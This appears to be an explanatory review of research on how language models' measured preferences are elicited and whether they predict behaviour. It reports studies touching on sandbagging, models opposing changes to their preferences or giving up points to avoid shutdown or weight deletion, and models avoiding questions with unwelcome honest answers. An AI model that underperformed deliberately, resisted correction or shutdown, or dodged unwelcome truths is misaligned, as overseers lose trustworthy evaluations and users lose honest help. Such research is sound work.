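# Whether language models act on their measured preferences, and how prompts and interaction design change this

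## What a model preference is, and when it affects action

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. In research on these models, a preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another. Researchers measure preferences by asking a model to choose, rank or rate things such as charities, policies or tasks, a procedure they call elicitation. The answers are often consistent enough to form a ranking. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether that ranking predicts what the model does outside the questionnaire.

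Take a user who has won $1,000 and asks a chatbot which of two charities should get the money. The same user then enters a quiz and asks for help with a true-or-false question about a short passage, mentioning that the prize will go to one of those charities. The charity question has two acceptable answers, so a disposition to favour one charity can decide it. The reading question has one correct answer whichever charity benefits. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, put both kinds of request to five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. (Their published prompts hide the kind of recipient behind a placeholder, so "charity" is a stand-in.)

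The two requests differ in discretion, the room a request leaves for more than one acceptable response. In the charity question, a preference can determine the answer without making it wrong. In the reading question, a preference could show only in how often the model answers correctly or whether it answers at all. Much ordinary work falls between the two, such as writing an essay or a translation, which has many acceptable versions, some better than others. A preference is action-relevant when it changes what a model does in a task other than the one used to measure it.

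*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as dispositions to choose, so that the definition doesn't depend on whether models are conscious. A model "chooses" a charity when its output names that charity, and the disposition is stable if the model makes the same choice when researchers repeat the question or swap the order of the options. A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because models usually generate text with some randomness.

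### Four kinds of evidence under two names

Economists separate stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do. Researchers who study language models have borrowed the two names and spread them over at least four kinds of evidence:

- A stated preference is what a model says it prefers or endorses in answer to a direct question, when nothing follows from the answer. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models, for instance, whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations.
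- A contextual choice is a choice in a concrete but hypothetical scenario. In the prompt that Gu and colleagues paired with the question about stereotypes, a nurse walks into a room and the model must fill a blank with "she" or "he".
- A performed choice is one that the model must then carry out. Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter and a longer batch of the same work, such as 5 or 10 temperatures to convert from Fahrenheit, and each model had to complete the batch it picked.
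- Behaviour in real use is what a model does for people who bring it their own business, including the charities it recommends to them and the requests it turns down. No experimenter has picked the options.

Researchers have used the word "revealed" for most of the preferences on this list. Gu and colleagues apply it to the pronoun that follows "the nurse". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) applies it to a single output token (a word or piece of a word) in a forced choice, a question that accepts only one of the listed options. Wang and colleagues reserve the word for choices with consequences and object that Gu and colleagues used hypothetical scenarios. Yet they accept it for the preferences inferred from medical diagnoses in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), although no patient's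 treatment depended on those diagnoses either.

Stated preferences and contextual choices need separate names because they can differ within one model on one subject, as the diagnostic study illustrates. Yamin and colleagues gave models case descriptions and asked, in separate queries, for the probability of illness and for a decision: ill, not ill, or defer. They then estimated which relative losses from error would best explain the decisions. Leaving deferral aside, let p be the probability of illness, M the loss from missing an illness and F the loss from a false alarm. Calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of p × M, and calling the patient ill has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. A model that minimises expected loss switches to "ill" once p exceeds F / (F + M). If it switches at 20%, it is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues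 also asked the models to report their own ratios, and for every model tested, the reported ratios were a poor match for those its decisions implied.

A performed choice comes closer to action, but how much closer is debatable. Wang and colleagues compare their design to economic experiments in which people do best by choosing truthfully, because they receive what they choose. But the only consequence for a model that chooses a longer batch of conversions is that it produces more text, and whether this gives its choice any extra weight is part of what needs testing. Simulated requests such as the charity question resemble real use more closely still, but they are open to evaluation awareness, in which a model may believe, correctly or not, that it is facing a test.

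### How training could leave preferences that nobody specified

Developers write down some of the dispositions they intend a model to have. A tendency to favour one charity over another is probably not among them, but training can produce one in several ways.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from sources with very different outlooks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that Reddit users, for example, are far from representative of the wider population, and argue that the result is a mixture of perspectives with no single coherent one behind it. Post-training then adjusts the model towards helpful and acceptable answers, often using a reward model, a second model that scores candidate answers as a human judge might. The reward model can also inherit leanings from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models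 Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. Both scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models assign to such words.

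Post-training adds its own leanings. The people or programs that judge answers have to use discretion where the written principles conflict or don't settle the matter. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on such judgements develop their own ways of interpreting the principles. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of the balance of opinions in the training data. It used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ, and varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training covered, models that answered directly leaned further towards the group that supplied more of the answers than the training set did. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this amplification.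 Smaller models trained on these models' outputs also picked up the leanings, even when the outputs contained no explicit opinion questions.

These accounts partly conflict. Trhlik and colleagues argue from earlier research that post-training mostly changes style and leaves values largely intact. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, supervised post-training alone could place Llama-3.1-8B almost anywhere between the parties. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the training mixture. Perhaps post-training changes the opinions its data cover and leaves many others as they were after pretraining. For commercial models, how much each stage contributes is mostly unknown. Wang and colleagues call some of their findings emergent, such as an aversion to tedious tasks, because training objectives do not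 easily explain them, but they had no pretrained versions to compare and could not tell at which stage the aversion arose.

### What a measured ranking might amount to

A consistent ranking is compatible with several quite different states of affairs.

A measured preference may be an artefact of the test. *From Retrieval to Weights*, a 2026 paper on small models, reviews evidence that models favour particular option labels, such as the letter A, regardless of what they stand for. A forced choice can also produce a preference where the model has no settled disposition. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values they put first and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as replies. Neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. A complete ranking from forced choices may therefore contain many positions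 that reflect little underlying disposition. Neutral replies do not prove that a model has no preference, however, since it can learn to sound neutral.

A ranking can also pass every check on the format and still have no influence on other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to part of each model's choices, and the rankings predicted the remaining choices with 94.4% average accuracy. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work written for a high-ranked outcome to that written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

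A preference may instead influence some outputs and not others. Slama and colleagues found that charity advice closely followed the models' rankings, while differences in reading accuracy were small and inconsistent. We would expect this pattern if a preference's influence depends on how much discretion the model has. But the two requests also differ in other ways. Asking which charity should get the money closely resembles the questions used to produce the ranking.

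Finally, a model may not have a single preference ranking. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare countries on questions such as which has the better "vibes" or the more interesting culture. They asked these questions both on their own and within a deployment context, meaning a larger task such as writing a news article or a video blog script. Relative to its own average, each model favored countries of the Global South more in the video script and countries of the Global North more when the question stood alone. If so, a ranking from standalone questions describes the model's preferences in one setting among several and is not its "real" ranking.

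More than one of these possibilities can hold for the same model. It might firmly prefer one charity to another, choose between two others based on the order in which they are listed, and rank a third pair differently depending on whether it is writing a news article or a blog.

A change in design can alter how strongly a preference influences a model's actions, or it can alter the model's ranking of the options. Suppose a model recommends charity A over charity B in 70% of conversations. A new prompt that raises the figure to 90% has activated the preference. One that lowers it towards 50% has suppressed the preference, provided the model would still rank A first if asked. If the model now ranks B first, the prompt has changed the ranking. Researchers cannot always distinguish suppression from a ranking that is starting to reverse by looking at the percentages alone, so they need to measure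 the ranking again under the new conditions.

The studies above offer a possible example each of activation, suppression and a changed ranking. To reduce refusals, Slama and colleagues added a sentence to the charity question conceding that the decision was subjective. They note that this sentence may also have activated the models' preferences by implicitly permitting the models to bring them into the advice. They suggest that presenting the reading question as help for a user may have suppressed preferences, because training rewards helpfulness so strongly. The move towards the Global South in video scripts is a changed ranking, at least for the countries that traded places.

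Suppression may explain the weak effects on reading accuracy, but Slama and colleagues also consider that the preferences might be shallow associations from training data, strong enough to rank options but too weak to direct behaviour. A suppressed preference could still affect behaviour when a request is ambiguous or when a model has had less helpfulness training. A shallow association might never matter much, although its effects could grow with model size.

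### Why the answer matters

The most immediate concern is that a model may help some users less than others. A user who asks about two charities sees one recommendation but not the ranking behind it. If the ranking also affects what the model refuses or how well it does the work, people who make the same request for different causes will get different help, and they can't easily notice.

Developers and governments use evaluation scores to measure what models can do. If a model performs better when it favours the subject or beneficiary of a task, its score reflects both ability and preference, and any safety argument that relies on the score has the same problem.

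The remaining reason concerns sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Earlier experiments found that models can underperform when told to, but this shows only that they can follow an unusual instruction. To underperform for its own ends, a model would need to favour some outcome over the one its users intend, and to act on that preference without being told to. Slama and colleagues therefore treat preferences that influence behaviour as a necessary condition for this kind of sandbagging. Such preferences are far from sufficient, since the model would also have to connect a poor result with the outcome it favours. In a summary for the Institute, Slama and colleagues state that they did not measure sandbagging itself.

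The argument is sound, but a negative result for one preference does not rule out sandbagging. Researchers would need to show that none of the relevant preferences affects behaviour. A model that reads just as accurately whichever charity benefits might have other dispositions, for example about its own retraining, that do affect what it does. Poor work is also ambiguous evidence that a model is acting on its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse when success would fund a harmful cause, with judges preferring that work over work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality may come from that training rather than from any goal of the model's own.

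## How forced-choice tests turn answers into a ranking

Most rankings of a model's preferences come from a procedure that psychologists developed for people. Researchers write a list of options, show the model two at a time and ask which it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used 500 short descriptions of events. Some were about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others were about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. The prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and accepted only "A" or "B". The answers had no consequences, so they are stated preferences.

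To allow for chance and the order of the options, Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, sent each prompt ten times. If a model picks the kayak over $10 in 14 of the 20 replies, its estimated probability of preferring the kayak is 70%.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the length of the list. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios and queries the model ten times about each, for a total of 102,960 calls. Mazeika and colleagues had a list of 500 outcomes, which makes 124,750 pairs, and they asked about only some of them. They started with randomly chosen pairs and used the model's answers to estimate a provisional value for each outcome. They then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated values and had appeared in few earlier comparisons. A choice between outcomes with very different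 values, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, would have taught them very little. For the same number of questions, this method gave more accurate results than picking pairs at random.

### Fitting a number to each option

To get from percentages to a ranking, researchers give each option a utility, a number chosen so that differences between numbers predict the choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an option's value varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. Whichever option has the higher value on a given occasion wins. The probability of choosing option i over option j is then

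P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has an average of 1 and the $10 an average of 0. If both have a spread of 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model should choose the kayak 76% of the time. If both have a spread of 0.5, the same gap between the averages gives 92%. A program searches for the averages and spreads that best reproduce the recorded choices. Only the differences between averages matter. Adding 5 to every average would change no prediction, so a utility below zero doesn't mean that the model would rather avoid the outcome.

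Wang and colleagues used the simpler Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score β and no spread of its own:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

They report the scores on the Elo scale, best known from chess ratings, which multiplies β by 400/ln 10, or about 174. In Elo points E, the formula becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)/400))

For a gap of 600 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1.5), or about 0.032, so the model should choose the higher-rated option about 1/1.032, or 97%, of the time. For a gap of 100 points, it should do so about 64% of the time.

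A program will find best-fitting numbers for any set of answers, even answers that follow no order. The numbers are informative only if they predict choices left out of the fitting, as Zhou and Ackerman's rankings did. Researchers measure the share of left-out pairs in which the model usually chose the option with the higher utility. This test is demanding. With 500 outcomes, for example, only 1,000 fitted numbers (an average and a spread for each outcome) must account for up to 124,750 pairs. If a model answered each pair consistently but its answers to different pairs were unrelated, the share would be close to 50%.

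A more direct check is to look for cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. If a coin toss settled every pair, one in four triples would form a cycle.

### Coherent rankings with unintended contents

Mazeika and colleagues applied these checks to 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More capable models, as measured by scores on the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles.

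Mazeika and colleagues also tested for structure that a list of favourites need not have. First, they had the models compare gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with guaranteed outcomes. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. Second, they trained a simple linear predictor on the models' internal activations while the models processed a description of a single outcome. In larger models, this predictor accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The information behind the ranking is therefore present in the network before it is given a pair to compare, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information to choose.

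The rankings also included preferences that developers probably did not intend. Most models' rankings of 150 US policy proposals clustered together on the political left. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed.

The most striking results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that combined a quantity N with a subject, such as a number of lives in a particular country, and fitted a curve to each subject's utilities:

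U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two subjects is the ratio of quantities at which their curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having such a ranking when asked directly.

If two countries' curves share the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). When a is small, meaning that the model's answers hardly depend on how many lives are at stake, even a slight preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate. A ratio of ten to one may therefore result largely from insensitivity to numbers, and it doesn't imply that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten people for one in a decision it had to make.

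Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes to the prompt changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The rankings stayed similar across seven languages and when the researchers added typing errors, rephrased the question or replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also stayed similar when the question followed a long log about an unrelated software bug. But an irrelevant log is a mild test, and utilities can shift when the choice is part of the surrounding task.

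Training can change the rankings too. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, with a language model playing members of the public, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the assembly's choices. Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Giving up points to avoid a cost

A different design gave much less orderly results. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid something that might be bad for them. The model is told to maximise its points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty with a stated intensity from 0 to 10: shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), human oversight, reduced computing power or the loss of recent capabilities. A sixth version instead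 offers free time for picking 2. All of these consequences were hypothetical.

A model that weighs the penalty against the points should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and stop picking it as the penalty grows. Mikaelson and colleagues ran each version 50 times at each intensity on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found a clear trade-off in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, a weak one in 17, and none in 26. Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice regardless of how long the threatened shutdown would last, but gave up the three points at the smallest stated chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only when the chance of deletion reached 50%. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed statistically significant responses to all six consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

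This result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of coherent utilities, because a model that takes the three points every time is choosing consistently. It may have no disposition to avoid shutdown, or it may prioritise the instruction to maximise points over everything else. Its choices in the game would be the same in either case. The result does show that a model's response to one threat doesn't reliably predict its response to another.

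The count of five also depends on strict criteria. To qualify, a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step from 0 to 10, so a single stray answer among 50 could rule it out. Sonnet 4.5's choices ranged from 0% to 100% as capability restrictions became more severe, yet the result still counts as weak. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's gradual response to capability restrictions reached their top class, and the published prompt for capability restrictions mistakenly defines its scale by length of shutdown. The finding of no trade-off in 26 cases depends less on these details, although 12 of those cases come from two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

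Even a clear trade-off could be strategic, since a model that gets shut down can't earn points in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the last round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, and GPT-4o avoided oversight at lower intensities than before, which is the opposite of what a points strategy predicts. GPT-5's response to lost capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they take as partial support for the strategic explanation. But the test used 10 answers at each intensity instead of the original 50, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample may be enough to explain the loss of significance.

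### Choosing work and then doing it

In both of these studies, the model gave an answer and did nothing further. Wang and colleagues collected choices that 20 models from ten providers carried out.

Their first experiment, with the shorter and longer batches, used three tedious kinds of work, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three creative kinds, such as inventing metaphors. A model might favour shorter answers whatever the task, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious with creative work at the same output length. Models usually chose the shorter batch more often when the work was tedious, a pattern they call tedium aversion. This aversion was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among models that always reason before answering and 0.58, which was not statistically significant, among models that don't reason first.

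The second experiment used questions. Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent a question that each piece could have answered. For example, an essay on fungi became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. They mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other type, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements scored low with all 20 models. The gap between a model's highest and lowest categories was typically more than the 600 points in the worked example above.

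The leisure result may be confounded, because a language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote the others. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by asking the model to write in the messy style of real Quora users. But they also found that models prefer well-written questions, so some of the gap may come from style rather than subject.

For a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated the effects of individual features while holding the others constant. A question scored 310 points lower when an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome to the person asking. Under the Elo formula, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over one that matched it in every other labelled feature. Obscenity lowered the score by 463 points.

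Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy when a model avoids unwelcome truths, because the model escapes an awkward answer without flattering anyone. The choices alone can't confirm that models are avoiding these questions because the answers are unwelcome. The questions may share other features that the labels missed, and the labels came from the models themselves, which agreed only moderately with one another. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model answers such a question less honestly when it has no alternative.

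A third experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Scientific and technical work ranked near the top and real estate near the bottom. The rankings differed more between models than they did for the Quora questions.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and it weakened only to −0.60 after they removed the models that most favoured one position. On the professional tasks, the correlation after the same removal was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero.

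### When the letter decides

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label. A model that always answers "A" picks the kayak when the kayak is A and the $10 when the $10 is A. When the results are averaged over both orders, each option wins half the time, which is also the expected result for a model with no preference.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders of the options should count as indifferent, because models answer this way to express indifference when the format doesn't let them say so. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also improved the fit of the utilities for a wide range of models.

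The car example is persuasive because GPT-4o stops favouring one letter as soon as the stakes change. Other models favour a letter far more persistently. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as trade-offs at work, and collected 40 answers to each, half with the options in each order. It scored how far each model's choices were from an even split, from 0 (evenly split on every dilemma) to 1 (always on the same side of each). DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, but because swapping the order made its choices split almost evenly, it scored 0.06 and appeared almost perfectly neutral. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and favoured the same letter in both orders on 11 dilemmas, including one where it answered "B" all 40 times.

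Won and colleagues then kept the dilemmas and changed how they ran the models. They had first used Opus through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers. When they connected to the model directly, its score rose to 0.66 and the number of dilemmas decided by letter fell from 11 to 7. Turning on reasoning reduced that number to 4 but left the score about the same. DeepSeek's score went from 0.06 to 0.63 with reasoning on. The low scores therefore came from the setup and weren't evidence of neutral values. Won and colleagues claim only that the lower scores were uninterpretable, not that the higher ones are the models' true scores.

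Across the nine models, the share of dilemmas decided by letter had a correlation of −0.986 with the score. Won and colleagues warn against treating this as a discovery, because the score is calculated so that a dilemma decided by letter adds almost nothing to it. They recommend reporting the share next to any such score and comparing it with the level expected by chance. With 20 answers in each order, a model that answered at random would favour the same letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas.

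Wang and colleagues account for position bias by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. In Llama 3.3 70B, the advantage of the first position on professional tasks was 964 Elo points. Suppose such a model also has a 200-point preference for one task, which would give the task a 76% chance of winning if position had no effect. With the bias, the model picks the task 99.9% of the time when it comes first and 1.2% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.5%, which almost hides the preference. The extra term can recover it in principle, but the estimate then depends on the few trials in which the model picks the second option.

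Part of the rise in coherence may also come from labels and positions influencing answers less, with no change in how orderly the underlying preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer in larger models, and Wang and colleagues measured much weaker biases in models that reason before answering. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all their models because they consider choices that form cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That describes the answers fairly, but the cause matters for predicting what a model does in a task without lettered options.

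### What a coherent ranking establishes

If a ranking holds whichever option is shown first and also predicts choices between new pairs, the model's answers follow some stable rule, but that rule need not have anything to do with value. A model that always chose the alphabetically first option would produce no cycles and would pass the held-out test almost perfectly. The actual rankings are clearly not alphabetical, but they could still reflect a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various US politicians and fitted utilities to each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The method evidently works as well for an assigned character as for the default assistant.

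Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the rankings predict models' answers to open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. The result suggests that the rankings are more than a product of the A-or-B format. But the open questions still ask for a preference on the same subject, with no consequences, so the models may be answering much the same question twice.

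In Wang and colleagues' test, the model works on the task it chooses, but it gives the letter of its choice before starting, and the scores come from that letter. A model that chooses shorter sorting jobs over longer ones might still sort 160 words as carefully as 80 when a user asks it to.

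## From abstract principles to concrete cases, and the option not to choose

A model that ranks truthfulness above privacy in the abstract may still choose to keep someone's secret in a specific dilemma. How consistent the model appears when the two answers are compared depends on how closely the case matches the principle and whether the model is allowed to decline to choose.

### When a principle meets a case

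Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and paired them with 124 concrete cases. To measure a model's stated preference, they asked each general question in 11 wordings and counted how often the model endorsed each of two competing principles. They then counted how often its choices in the matching cases followed the same principles. If A is the principle that the model usually endorses, the deviation is

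D = |P(A in the cases) − P(A when stated)|

In their illustration, a model endorses the principle of pay according to contribution in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) and follows it in 5 of 10 cases (50%), so its deviation is 0.32.

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These averages don't show how often the models contradicted themselves. A model that endorses a principle in every wording and follows it in six cases out of ten has a deviation of 0.4, even though it favors that principle both in the abstract and in the concrete cases.

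Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ P(i in the cases) × log₁₀ [P(i in the cases) / P(i when stated)]

The sum covers both principles, and it grows large when a model often acts on a principle it almost never endorsed. GPT's average of 0.697 was well above Gemini's 0.424. Both measures use the same counts of answers and neither measures internal reasoning, so they don't support Gu and colleagues' inference that context alters GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. The divergence also depends on an arbitrary constant. Gu and colleagues add 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that always follows a principle it never endorsed scores log₁₀(1/0.001), or 3. One of GPT's scores is exactly 3.000, and a smaller constant would have made it larger.

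The individual pairs are more informative. GPT said it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a hypothetical car into one person to save five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve into two people. Gu and colleagues count the last choice as a deviation. But the general question didn't mention sacrificing two people, so the three answers don't contradict each other.

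In other pairs, the general question and the concrete case differ in subject as well as in detail. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose partners, which concerns people's preferences rather than the model's. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and has to say which of two women he likes. Lydia Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, objects in a blog post to casting the model as a person, and to treating the pronoun test with the nurse as evidence of gender bias. Wang and colleagues object to such hypothetical cases partly because a model would not plausibly take them for real choices.

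When Gu and colleagues replaced Peter with Kate, GPT switched from the better-looking candidate to the richer one. It explained its choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender, although only the sexes of the people involved had changed. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often such explanations are wrong. They gave models choices between, for example, two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important was the one with the largest estimated weight only 61.0% of the time. A model can therefore choose in a fairly stable way but describe its choices inaccurately, and a mismatch between principle and case may come from a poor self-report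 as well as from an unstable preference.

Some of models' value preferences shift in the same direction when questions move from the abstract to the concrete. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' scores on a 40-item questionnaire about human values with their answers to dilemmas that set one value against another. In the dilemmas, conformity fell in nine models, by an average of 0.99 on a six-point scale. Tradition and benevolence (here, care for people close to oneself) rose in all ten. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatic priorities. But a model can approve of every value in the questionnaire, while a dilemma forces a trade-off. Part of the shift may come from that difference, and might appear even if the dilemmas were abstract.

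### Letting the model answer "depends"

Mahajan and colleagues varied which answers a model could give. They used 16 values drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, including truthfulness, privacy, protection and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict. For contextual choices, they used 3,000 dilemmas from an existing dataset, AIRiskDilemmas. In one, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and has to take one of two actions. A language model had listed the values behind each action, and people had checked the lists. Choosing an action counts as a win for its values and a loss for the values behind the other action, and each value's Elo rating is calculated from these wins and losses.

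Each model therefore has two rankings of the same 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared them using Spearman's rank correlation, which, when no ranks are tied, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation between answers to the two varied widely across models. It rose markedly when only the abstract questions also offered "equal" and "depends", from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas offered these options too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

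Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of both rankings, which explains much of this pattern. In the abstract questions, this removes comparisons where the model has no firm priority. In the dilemmas, it leaves little to rank for some models because they gave so few decisive answers. Versions of Mistral's 8B model chose a neutral option almost every time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing an action.

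An invented example shows how one model can produce all three results. In forced-choice dilemmas, the model ranks truthfulness first, privacy second and creativity third. Researchers then ask it about each pair ten times in the abstract and allow "depends" as an answer. The model puts truthfulness above privacy twice and answers "depends" eight times. It does the same for truthfulness and creativity, but it puts privacy above creativity all ten times. Among the decisive answers, truthfulness wins 4 out of 4 comparisons, privacy 10 out of 12 and creativity 0 out of 12, which gives the same order as the dilemmas.

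If the "depends" option were removed, the eight undecided answers for each pair might split evenly, as they would if the model picked the first option whenever it was undecided and the researchers alternated the order. Truthfulness would then win 12 of its 20 comparisons, privacy 14 and creativity 4. Privacy would overtake truthfulness, and the correlation would drop to 0.5.

Finally, suppose the model can again answer "depends", now in the dilemmas as well, and takes a side in only four dilemmas. It chooses privacy over truthfulness twice, creativity over truthfulness once and privacy over creativity once. Truthfulness now ranks last, although it ranked first when the dilemmas forced a choice.

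| Where the model may answer "depends" | Order from abstract questions | Order from dilemmas | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | privacy, truthfulness, creativity | truthfulness, privacy, creativity | 0.5 |
| Abstract questions only | truthfulness, privacy, creativity | truthfulness, privacy, creativity | 1 |
| Both | truthfulness, privacy, creativity | privacy, creativity, truthfulness | −0.5 |

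The model has the same dispositions in every row, and none of the three figures is its true consistency. The second set-up is the most useful if the model will later have to make a decision, because it tests whether the priorities a model volunteers carry over to choices it can't avoid. It is a poorer guide to how a chatbot will behave when it can ask for more information or set out the considerations on each side.

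The second set-up also showed the only sign of a link with capability. Across 16 models, those with higher capability scores tended to show closer agreement between the two rankings (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02). The link was weaker and not statistically significant when Mahajan and colleagues used Pearson correlation instead.

Mahajan and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. They listed all 16 values in the order each model had ranked them, and told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, moved modestly closer to their stated rankings, but many others, including the Claude models, moved further away.

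*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a 2025 paper by Andy Liu and colleagues, had reported better results with shorter lists. According to Mahajan and colleagues, such prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. List length may not be the only obstacle. The instruction compares only the top value on each side, while the Elo ratings credit every value that supports the chosen action. A low-ranked value gains whenever it accompanies a high-ranked one, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly and still not reproduce its stated ranking.

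### From chosen letters to written replies

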